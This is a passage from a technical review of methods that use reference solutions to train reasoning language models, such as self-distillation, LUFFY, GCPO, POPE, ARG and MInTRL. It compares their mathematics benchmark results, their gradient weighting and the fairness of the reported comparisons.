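There is a close link to the likelihood rewards. Suppose the teacher has only the reference answer and its probabilities follow the posterior exactly. At the start of training, the log-ratios of teacher to student probabilities, added up over a whole trace, are then

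$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid x, y^*)}{\pi_\theta(z \mid x)} = \log p(z) - \log P.$$

This is the log-probability reward minus a baseline, divided among the tokens. The four traces would receive totals of 0.87, 0.28, −1.33 and −3.63. A real teacher only approximates the posterior, so its token scores may also reflect the style of the solution or the wording of the prompt.

Zhao and colleagues found that the two copies could differ more on connecting words than on mathematical tokens, so they capped each vocabulary item's contribution to the loss to limit the effect of style. They trained three Qwen3 models for 100 steps with one reply of up to 1,024 tokens per question, whereas GRPO used eight replies of up to 16,000 tokens. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on three competition sets.

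| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on solutions | GRPO, best | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| 4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| 8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The "best" columns use whichever checkpoints scored highest on the tests. OPSD at step 100 beats GRPO's best result only for the smallest model.

OPSD uses much less compute than GRPO. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, trained the same three models with OPSD and GRPO for 50 steps on identical mathematics questions. OPSD took between 0.7 and 2.2 GPU-hours, and GRPO took between 114 and 280. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 34.0% to 38.0% with OPSD and to 37.1% with GRPO, but OPSD lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 64.1% to 60.8%.

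### How much the solution contributes

Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write a long exploratory trace before replying. Zhao and colleagues switched it on for the teacher and off for the student during training, because this combination worked best. The teacher therefore had both the solution and the thinking mode as advantages over the student.

Li and colleagues separated them by also training with a teacher that did not have the solution. With this combination of modes, average accuracy across the three model sizes, tested with thinking on, rose from 53.5% to 56.2% when the teacher had the solution and to 55.4% when it did not. When both copies used thinking mode, training with the solution lowered accuracy to 50.7%.

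Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found an even larger effect when they tested students with thinking turned off. After 100 steps, students whose teachers had no solution outscored students whose teachers had the solution by 15.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 8.6 points at 8 billion. They call this "reasoning arbitrage", meaning that the student learns to do in one mode what the same model could already do in the other.

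The content of the extra information also mattered less than expected. Li and colleagues trained five models with both copies in the same mode and varied what the teacher had in its prompt. The table shows the average change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Teacher's extra information | Replies of up to 256 tokens | Replies of up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
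| Solution to an unrelated problem | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Correct answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

In another test on questions with whole-number answers, Qwen3-1.7B scored 39.9% with correct answers in the teacher's prompt and 40.8% to 42.2% with wrong ones. OLMo-3-7B-Think got worse in every condition. If training were transferring the teacher's knowledge of the answer, wrong answers should have clearly hurt performance.

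### Justifying instead of deriving

The main objection to all methods that reveal the answer is that the model may justify the answer instead of deriving it. If the model starts by assuming the answer is 8/5 and then looks for support, the resulting trace is useless to a model that doesn't know the answer.

The exact posterior offers only limited protection. If a lucky guess and a derivation both lead to the answer with certainty, it raises their probabilities by the same factor. But no trace can become more than $1/P$ times as likely as without the answer. A model with the answer in its prompt has no such limit, and may often write justifications that it would practically never produce from the question alone. Checking the final answer, as STaR does, won't catch these traces, because a model that has the answer can copy it.

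How often this happens depends on the problem. Qiu and Agarwal selected MATH problems that each model had failed in twelve attempts. Adding the worked solution to the prompt raised accuracy from 0–3% to 41–64%. In a blind audit of the improved replies, only 45.7% gave a self-contained derivation, and a third closely reproduced the supplied solution. In a similar audit on another dataset, 87.5% were self-contained.

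A teacher that can reach the answer may still be poor at finding mistakes. When Qiu and Agarwal cut off traces just after an error, giving the teacher the solution raised the share it could continue to a correct answer by 22.5 to 26 percentage points. But when they asked the teacher whether these partial traces were correct so far, it flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the faulty ones, even with the solution in its prompt. The teacher may be using the solution to solve the problem again without locating the error. Its token probabilities were no better at identifying faulty traces, since in most settings they diverged from the student's about as much on correct traces as on wrong ones.

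Knowing the solution also changes how a model writes. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 fairly hard problems. Without help, its replies averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 expressions of uncertainty such as "wait" and "maybe", and 30% were right. When the model was shown the full solutions, its replies averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 such expressions, and 98% were right.

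They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct replies of each kind.

| Test | Before training | Unguided replies | Solution-guided replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8 | 51.0 | 20.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9 | 40.0 | 12.7 |
| MATH-500 | 92.2 | 90.9 | 65.5 |

Every reply in both sets had the right answer, so this is the strongest evidence that reasoning written with a solution in view can fail to transfer. But the guided replies were also about six times shorter, so the missing expressions of doubt may not have caused the damage. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tests the role of doubt more directly by fine-tuning models on their own correct traces with the doubt suppressed. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 6.7% for one model and from 16.7% to 3.3% for another, but the test has 30 problems, so these drops are only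 two and four problems.

Letting the student write the text doesn't remove the problem. When Kim and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model by self-distillation on its own replies, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. On chemistry questions, the same kind of training shortened replies and quickly improved scores. Kim and colleagues suggest that a confident, compressed style is enough when training covers a narrow range of tasks, and that expressing doubt matters more on unfamiliar problems.

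Hesitating less is not always harmful, though. Models trained with RAVR wrote "wait" less often than those trained with GRPO, but they were more accurate on average and wrote "alternatively" more often on mathematics. The difference may arise because RAVR's prompt allows reflection and backtracking, and its penalty discourages reasoning that the model wouldn't write unaided.

### Safeguards

RAVR's monologue prompt is the simplest precaution, and training often became unstable when Lin and colleagues left it out. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that traces contain fewer self-corrections when the model writing them can see an expert solution. As a stronger precaution, its method has the student write as much of each trace as possible, and the copy that sees the solution takes over only when necessary.

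Another precaution is to show the teacher less of the solution. *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning* (2026) criticises always showing all of it, and Kim and colleagues found a smaller loss when they removed the solution's exploratory part and kept the final write-up. But in Li and colleagues' comparison, showing only the answer did worse than showing the full solution, so less information isn't always better. Training only on the start of each reply seems safer, since the full solution helped on average with 256-token replies but not with longer ones.

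Purified OPSD, a method by Shen and colleagues, corrects the teacher's probabilities by discounting tokens that the solution alone makes likely and keeping the target close to what the model would predict from the question. Qiu and Agarwal tested it with the teacher and student both in thinking mode. Without the solution, the teacher would start out identical to the student and teach it nothing, so any gain must come from the solution. After 100 steps, ordinary OPSD had lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 3.6 points, while the purified version had raised it by 0.7 to 1.9. The gain is small, but it is the clearest sign that showing the solution only to the teacher can improve the student's reasoning.

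Selecting good explanations was less successful. In a small pilot, Qiu and Agarwal fine-tuned students on corrections that were right and self-contained. The students became better at predicting such corrections, but they recovered from errors on their own no better than students trained with ordinary OPSD. The models already solved 86% to 92% of held-out questions, which left little room for improvement. But training on corrections alone lowered accuracy on five competition sets by 7.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.4 points for the 8-billion-parameter one.

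*Teach Yourself Where to Look* (Arib, Akter and Swapnil, 2026) trains the student to match the teacher's attention as well as its predictions. Attention is how a model weights earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. The method removes the teacher's attention to the solution, which the student doesn't have, and rescales the rest. Across three model sizes, it scored 5.0 to 8.4 points higher than ordinary OPSD. But ordinary OPSD lost accuracy in these experiments, so part of the lead comes from avoiding that loss.

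## Training on reasoning written by someone else

Self-distillation uses a solution only to score text that the model wrote. A trainer can also put text from the solution into the reply that the model learns from. This exposes the model to reasoning it would almost never sample. But the policy gradient is derived for text that the current model wrote, so the trainer has to decide how much weight to give each token from the solution.

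### Why outside text is not just another sample

Suppose that a source $\mu$, such as a person or a stronger model, wrote the reply $o$. The trainer can correct for this by multiplying by an importance ratio:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(o \mid x)}{\mu(o \mid x)}\, R(o)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\right].$$

This correction is exact if the source could have written anything the model might write, but it is rarely useful. If the model gives each token 80% of the probability that the source gives it, the ratio for a 100-token solution is $0.8^{100}$, or about 2 in 10 billion. The correction also recovers the on-policy gradient, which is near zero on questions the model almost never solves. The source's probabilities may also be unknown. Nobody can say how likely a human author was to write a given sentence, and another model may divide the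 text into different tokens.

GRPO computes a separate ratio for each token, which avoids the long product. But each ratio ignores how unlikely the model was to produce the preceding text, so the correction is no longer exact. Tokens with low probability under the model also still have little influence on the update. For example, if the key step of a solution begins with a token that has probability 0.5 under the source and 0.001 under the model, its ratio is 0.002. A routine token with probability 0.9 under both has a ratio of 1. If a single parameter sets each token's log-odds, the gradients of these ratios are about 0.002 for the key token and 0.1 for the routine one.

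The trainer can instead divide by the probability that the model itself gave the token before the update. The ratio then starts at 1, and the key token gets a push of 0.999. But clipping at 20% stops the key token at a probability of 0.0012 and, as with random rewards, never limits a token that is already likely. Clipping therefore limits learning on the tokens the model has most to learn from.

### LUFFY

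LUFFY, the method in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), groups seven of the model's replies with one complete solution from DeepSeek-R1 that a verifier has accepted. Each reply's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of all eight, so the solution's influence fades as the model improves, without any schedule. If the model's seven replies all fail, the solution has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has −0.125. If six succeed, the solution and the six successes each have 0.125, and the failure has −0.875.

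LUFFY sets the source's probability to 1, so the ratio is the model's probability $p$ for the token. In a first version, training mainly reinforced solution tokens to which the model already gave a high probability, and the model's entropy fell faster than in ordinary reinforcement learning. Yan and colleagues therefore replaced $p$ with $p/(p+0.1)$, a change they call policy shaping. The table shows the resulting push on a token's log-odds for an advantage of 1.

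| Token's probability | Plain ratio | With shaping | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.999 |

With shaping, the push is largest for tokens with a probability of about 8%. A token with a probability of 0.1% gets ten times the push it would get without shaping, but only a hundredth of what supervised fine-tuning would give it. LUFFY therefore concentrates on tokens the model was fairly close to choosing.

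Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 45,000 problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six mathematics tests and on three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Method | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| On-policy reinforcement learning | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.1 | 47.5 |
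| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| LUFFY, trained for longer | 50.4 | 61.8 |

The gain depends on how the trainer weights the solutions. Adding them without shaping gave 44.4% on mathematics, slightly below on-policy training. Shaping raised this to 47.8%, and also removing clipping from the model's own replies raised it to 50.1%. Neither change helped when the groups contained no outside solutions.

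Yan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on harder problems. Its reward fell to zero with on-policy training but rose steadily with LUFFY.

Other teams have had trouble reproducing LUFFY's benefits. In experiments reported in *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025), LUFFY collapsed partway through training and often did worse than on-policy methods. The paper attributes this to the large difference between the outside text and the model's own.

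Comparing the model's own replies and a stronger model's replies with one mean reward may add to the instability. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond On-Policy Exploration*, studied diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in many positions at once. Training collapsed when the two kinds of reply shared a mean, but stayed stable when the trainer processed their rewards separately. In an ordinary language model, the stronger model's reward is a constant in the baseline for the model's own replies, so it cancels on average and adds only noise. The proof of this needs exact log-probabilities, which diffusion models do not provide, so the collapse may be partly specific to them.

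### Group Contrastive Policy Optimization

In *Group Contrastive Policy Optimization* (GCPO), Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use an outside solution only when all 16 replies in a group fail. GCPO then replaces one of the failed replies with a correct solution from DeepSeek-R1. It uses GRPO's usual weights for one success in sixteen, which are 3.87 for the correct solution and −0.26 for each of the other 15 replies.

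The ratio's denominator is the model's own earlier probability for each token, so every token in the solution starts at full strength, as in supervised fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues say plainly that this ratio limits the size of the update and does not correct for the source. At the start of an update, the method increases

$$s(o^*) - \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15} s(o_i),$$

where $o^*$ is the solution, the $o_i$ are the failures and $s$ is the average log-probability per token. The model therefore learns to prefer the solution to the mistakes it is currently making. Penalising the mistakes is not enough. When Wu and colleagues gave the solution the same negative weight as the failures, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 15.4%, compared with 19.6% for the full method and 17.8% before training.

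GCPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on ten mathematics tests from 38.9% to 47.6%. DAPO raised it to 44.7%, while LUFFY lowered it to 33.9% and supervised fine-tuning on the solutions lowered it to 29.2%. An 8-billion-parameter model started at 65.4% and reached 67.0% with GCPO, 66.5% with LUFFY and 66.3% with DAPO.

Both starting models had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's text, so the solutions were probably more familiar to them than outside text usually is, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

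### Starting from part of a solution

The model can read the beginning of a solution and write the rest, instead of learning the whole solution. In *POPE* (Privileged On-Policy Exploration), Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) apply this to problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they try openings of several lengths from a human-written solution and keep the shortest one from which the model succeeds at least once. If none works, they use an opening of random length, shorter than a quarter of the solution.

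The trainer puts this opening in the prompt and tells the model to build on it. Half of the training prompts contain an opening, and the rest contain only the problem. The loss covers only what the model writes, so the model never learns to reproduce the solution's text, and training stays on-policy for the prompts it uses.

To explain why this helps on problems without an opening, Qu and colleagues suggest that the model first learns to finish from a promising intermediate point, and then only has to reach a similar point on the original problem. Reasoning models often restate and recheck earlier steps, so they also practise some of the steps that lead to that point.

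An experiment supports this explanation. When the prompt included an instruction not to repeat or refer to the supplied opening steps, the model solved more problems with those steps but fewer without them.

The table gives percentages for models trained on 256 hard problems. The training data did not include the AIME 2025 or HMMT 2025 competitions.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
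|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Fine-tuning on full solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| Fine-tuning on openings plus the model's own endings | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 30.1 |

The same human solutions thus helped when used as prompts but did harm when used as training targets. Fine-tuning on even the short openings lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by ten points. Qu and colleagues also tried LUFFY with the human solutions but could not get it to train stably.

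Guidance helped most when Qu and colleagues mixed 1,000 easier problems into the training set. Adding these problems without guidance lowered pass@1 on the hard problems from 13.6% to 2.2%, compared with 14.0% when guidance was used. They attribute the fall to interference, in which learning from problems the model can already solve slows progress on the others. Part of the fall may instead reflect the smaller share of training spent on hard problems.

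### How much of the solution to reveal

Giving the model a longer opening from the reference solution makes success more likely but leaves the model less to do. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (Wang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses this tradeoff. In its method, Adaptive Reference Guidance (ARG), the trainer keeps the opening and the model's continuation if the continuation is correct, and otherwise uses the full reference solution, so it always has a correct reply.

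The ideal replies to learn from would be the model's own correct ones. Let $\nu$ be their distribution and $P$ the model's success rate. Fine-tuning on replies from $\nu$ follows the gradient of $\log P$, just as fine-tuning on posterior traces does for the reference answer. If the kept replies come from a different distribution $Q$, which stays fixed during the update, the average update becomes

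$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim Q}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \log P - \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \nu).$$

The extra term makes the model's correct replies more like the supplied ones in style, but it does not affect how often the model is right.

Wang and colleagues calculate this distance exactly. For an opening of $t$ tokens, let $d_t$ be the chance that the model finishes correctly in a way that differs from the reference solution $r$. Let $S_t$ be the surprisal of the rest of the reference, which is minus the log-probability that the model gives it after the opening. Then

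$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_t \,\|\, \nu) = \log\frac{P}{\pi_\theta(r \mid x)} - d_t S_t + (1-d_t)\log(1-d_t).$$

The first term does not depend on the opening, and the last is always between −0.37 and 0, so the best opening is roughly the one with the largest product $d_t S_t$. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

| Opening | Chance of a new correct ending, $d_t$ | Surprisal of the rest, $S_t$ | Product |
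|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 200 | 2 |
| Half | 0.25 | 100 | 25 |
| Nearly all | 0.90 | 10 | 9 |

The model succeeds most often when given the longest opening of the solution, but it then writes little of the solution itself. Giving it half the solution is better here, even though three quarters of its continuations fail.

Estimating $d_t$ separately for every question would take too many samples, so ARG learns one distribution over a few levels of guidance and shares it across questions. When a continuation succeeds, the level that produced it receives a reward of $S_t/S_0$, the share of the solution's surprisal that the model had to replace. When a continuation fails, the level receives no reward. When Wang and colleagues rewarded every success equally, pass@12 fell from 67.3% to 63.3% for Qwen3-4B and from 70.0% to 64.0% for Qwen3-8B.

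In GRPO, ARG acts only when all eight replies in a group fail. It then samples eight more replies that start from different amounts of the solution, including some that start from none, and replaces up to four of the failures with correct ones. At most one of the replacements may begin with part of the solution. Unlike POPE, ARG also trains the model to write that opening.

Wang and colleagues tested it on five competitions with 150 problems in total. The table shows the results of putting different kinds of reply into the failed groups for Qwen3-4B.

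| Addition to failed groups | Pass@12 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | 56.7 | 28.4 |
| Correct replies from eight more unguided attempts | 60.0 | 34.0 |
| ARG | 67.3 | 41.1 |

The extra unguided attempts produced a usable reply in 32.5% of the failed groups, and ARG did so in 66.0%. But ordinary GRPO scored 64.0% on pass@12, so ARG's advantage over GRPO is smaller than it looks in this table. BREAD, an earlier method that also uses openings, scored 66.7%, solving one problem fewer than ARG. With Qwen3-8B, ARG solved four more problems than BREAD.

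The first row of the table seems to conflict with GCPO's results. Both methods put a full solution into groups where every reply fails, but GCPO did better than ordinary training and this version of ARG did worse. The starting models may explain the difference, since GCPO's models had already learned from the solutions' author. GCPO also clips the update, while ARG trains on inserted text without clipping.

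### Short corrections inside the model's own text

An outside model can also step in only where the reasoning goes wrong. In *MINTRL* (Minimal Intervention Reinforcement Learning; Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026), the model writes mathematics in chunks of 512 tokens, and a judge checks each chunk, with at most four checks per reply. If the judge finds a mistake, the trainer deletes everything from the first wrong step onwards, the judge writes a correction of at most 64 tokens, and the model continues from there.

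Chen and colleagues use a simple model to illustrate how far supplied tokens could extend the range of replies a language model finds. If the right next token always has a probability of at least 1%, supplying three such tokens can produce replies up to a million times less likely than those the language model would normally find.

The reply now has two authors, and ratios for the judge's tokens could be unstable. MInTRL avoids ratios to the judge's probabilities by turning training into a regression. Suppose the goal is to maximise reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current model $\pi_t$. The best policy $\pi^*$ then satisfies, for every possible reply,

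$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(o \mid x)}{\pi_t(o \mid x)} = R(o) - V(x),$$

where $V(x)$ depends only on the question. Whoever wrote the reply, the equation holds, so the trainer can minimise the squared difference between its two sides. In practice, MInTRL replaces $V(x)$ with the mean reward of replies that the model wrote without help.

One version, MInTRL-Const, also replaces the current model's log-probability for each of the judge's tokens with a constant $\kappa$. At the start of an update, the strength of the push on the whole reply is then proportional to

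$$A(o) + \beta \sum_{j} \big(\kappa - \log \pi_t(o_j \mid x, o_{<j})\big),$$

where $A(o)$ is the advantage and the sum covers the judge's tokens. If $\kappa$ is −1 and the model gives one of these tokens a probability of 0.001, that token adds $5.9\beta$. This is a bonus for imitation that doesn't depend on the reward, and it can outweigh a negative advantage. The other version, MInTRL-Proxy, keeps the model's own probabilities and has no such bonus.

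Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the judge. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on three mathematics competitions and three programming tests.

| Method | 1.7B, mathematics | 1.7B, programming | 4B, mathematics | 4B, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.4 | 40.4 | 14.8 | 52.5 |
| GRPO | 17.7 | 47.0 | 52.7 | 65.8 |
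| Fine-tuning on the judge's solutions, then GRPO | 25.2 | 59.9 | 51.8 | 70.8 |
| MENTOR | 26.0 | 50.8 | 55.4 | 71.8 |
| MInTRL-Proxy | 29.6 | 55.6 | 51.2 | 71.9 |
| MInTRL-Const | 35.5 | 62.0 | 55.7 | 72.6 |

MENTOR is an earlier method that inserts expert guidance into replies and trains with a GRPO-style objective. MInTRL-Const clearly outperforms it with the smaller model but barely does with the larger one. All these figures come from the checkpoint with the best average on the test questions, so they are somewhat inflated.

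Chen and colleagues varied the number and length of corrections and found that accuracy peaked when the judge wrote roughly 2% to 4% of the tokens. With too much correction, the model did worse than with none. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that about 4% of token choices account for most of what reinforcement learning changes.

A stronger judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did not consistently improve the results, perhaps because its corrections were less familiar to the model. The model can also act as its own judge. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct corrected its own replies using extra information in its prompt, MInTRL-Proxy averaged 52.3% on mathematics, compared with 47.3% for GRPO.

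*Recycling Failures* (2026) takes a similar approach. One model scores individual steps to find an error, and a stronger model rewrites only that part.

### When to switch guidance on

| Method | When it uses guidance | How guidance fades |
|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | In every group | The solution's advantage shrinks as the model succeeds more often |
| GCPO | When every reply in a group fails | It stops once a reply succeeds |
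| A²D | When a group's average reward is below a threshold | It stops above the threshold |
| POPE | In half of the prompts for hard problems | It does not fade |
| ARG | When every reply in a group fails | The method learns how much of the solution to reveal |
| MInTRL | When the judge finds a mistake | It ends after a preset phase of training |

The strongest evidence for adding the solution selectively comes from GCPO, in which Wu and colleagues tried adding it to every group, including those with successful replies. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy in per cent.

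| Test | Before training | Every group | Failed groups only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 17.8 | 9.9 | 19.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 19.2 | 20.4 | 23.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 36.4 | 38.5 | 46.7 |

Using solutions everywhere lowered scores by 9.7 points on AIME 2024 and 8.2 on OlympiadBench. But Wu and colleagues do not explain how this version weighted the model's own correct replies. If it treated them as GCPO's formula treats failures, it would have penalised correct reasoning, which could explain much of the drop.

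LUFFY also adds a solution to every group, yet it outperformed on-policy training in Yan and colleagues' experiments. It gives correct replies the same advantage as the solution, and it started from a model that had much more to learn from DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning. The two results therefore do not show that guidance in every group is always harmful.

Adding a solution only when a whole group fails is also a noisy rule. A model that solves a question 10% of the time fails all eight attempts in 43% of groups, so the trainer will sometimes add a solution for a question the model could have learned to solve from its own successes.

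*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) introduces A²D, which uses the average reward instead. When the average is below a threshold, the model tries the question again with a list of simpler sub-questions, and the trainer fine-tunes it on some of the correct replies. A second copy of the same model, trained to break problems down, writes the sub-questions, so A²D doesn't need a stronger model. A²D limits how many guided replies it uses per question because they tend to be similar.

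*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* describes a simpler, earlier method that reduces the share of outside text along a fixed curve, so that the second half of training is entirely on-policy. The paper criticizes this schedule for ignoring how much the model has learned. Its own method lowers the share as the model's exploration improves.

MInTRL's training data gives some support for its fixed cutoff. Replies with corrections at first earned clearly higher rewards than those without, but the gap gradually narrowed towards zero. A cutoff near the point where the gap reaches zero would lose little, though finding that point requires measuring the gap.

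ARG's learned schedule moved in the same direction. Late in training with Qwen3-8B, continuations succeeded 44% of the time when a quarter of the solution's surprisal was left and 24% when half was left. The method still came to favour leaving half, because those successes contained more of the model's own reasoning. None of these papers compares fixed and adaptive schedules with everything else held constant.

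### The price of greater reach

Outside text matters most when the model has almost no successes of its own, but that is also when the text is least like the model's writing. The drawback is clearest with supervised fine-tuning. Yan and colleagues used BLEU, a measure of word overlap from 0 to 100, to compare the trained models' replies with DeepSeek-R1's. The score was 8.8 after on-policy training, 44.8 after LUFFY and 57.5 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's replies also averaged 4,646 tokens, compared with 2,832 for LUFFY, and its wrong answers often contained long stretches of unproductive reasoning.

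Imitation can also reduce variety. Qu and colleagues found that fine-tuning for several passes on human solutions made the model memorise them and left it with too little randomness to explore. When they stopped earlier, the model's output was too random, and it could no longer write reliably in its own style or that of the solutions. Lighter guidance can instead preserve variety. MInTRL kept entropy higher than GRPO did and had better pass@k for every k up to 32.

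Generating good solutions also takes a lot of computation. In *Minerva* (2026), a project on analysing cyber threats, a teacher model needed more than a million attempts to produce one accepted solution for each of 32,000 questions, or 31.8 attempts per question. The project's own method needs at most 24 replies per question for an entire training run. GCPO allows DeepSeek-R1 up to 32 attempts at each question and drops those the model still can't solve, which excludes some of the questions where guidance would help most. Human solutions already exist for many problems, but POPE's results suggest that they make poor training targets.

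### Which comparisons are fair

Most comparisons leave out the work of producing the solutions or give only one method access to them.

| Comparison | Data | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| LUFFY and on-policy training | Same questions, but only LUFFY has solutions | Eight replies per group in both, excluding the teacher's work |
| Longer LUFFY run and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning | Solutions from the same teacher, but different questions in the second stage | Same number of GPU hours |
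| GCPO and DAPO | Same questions, but only GCPO has solutions | Same training settings, excluding the teacher's work |
| POPE and fine-tuning on openings | Same openings | Not matched |
| ARG and extra unguided attempts | Same questions, but only ARG has solutions | Same eight extra attempts per failed group |
| MInTRL with and without corrections | Same questions | Same training setup, excluding the judge's work |

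LUFFY gains 4.6 points over Yan and colleagues' own on-policy run. Its headline gain of 6.4 points is over an earlier model trained on different data. Its lead over fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning is less certain. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that bugs in the training software affected the fine-tuned baselines for LUFFY and for ReLIFT, which alternates between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The paper finds that fine-tuning before reinforcement learning works better than mixing the two.

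The same paper criticises SRFT, which combines both losses in every step, for training its fine-tuned baseline at a learning rate ten times lower than other methods'. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) tested SRFT's released 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that it performed far worse than the paper's own method. It also reports that training with another team's version of SRFT kept collapsing.

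Reruns can also be unfair to the older method if nobody tunes it. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which trains models to continue from openings written by other policies, took more care when it reran LUFFY. It kept the original split of seven replies and one solution, tried three values for the constant in the shaping function, and chose 0.1, as Yan and colleagues had.
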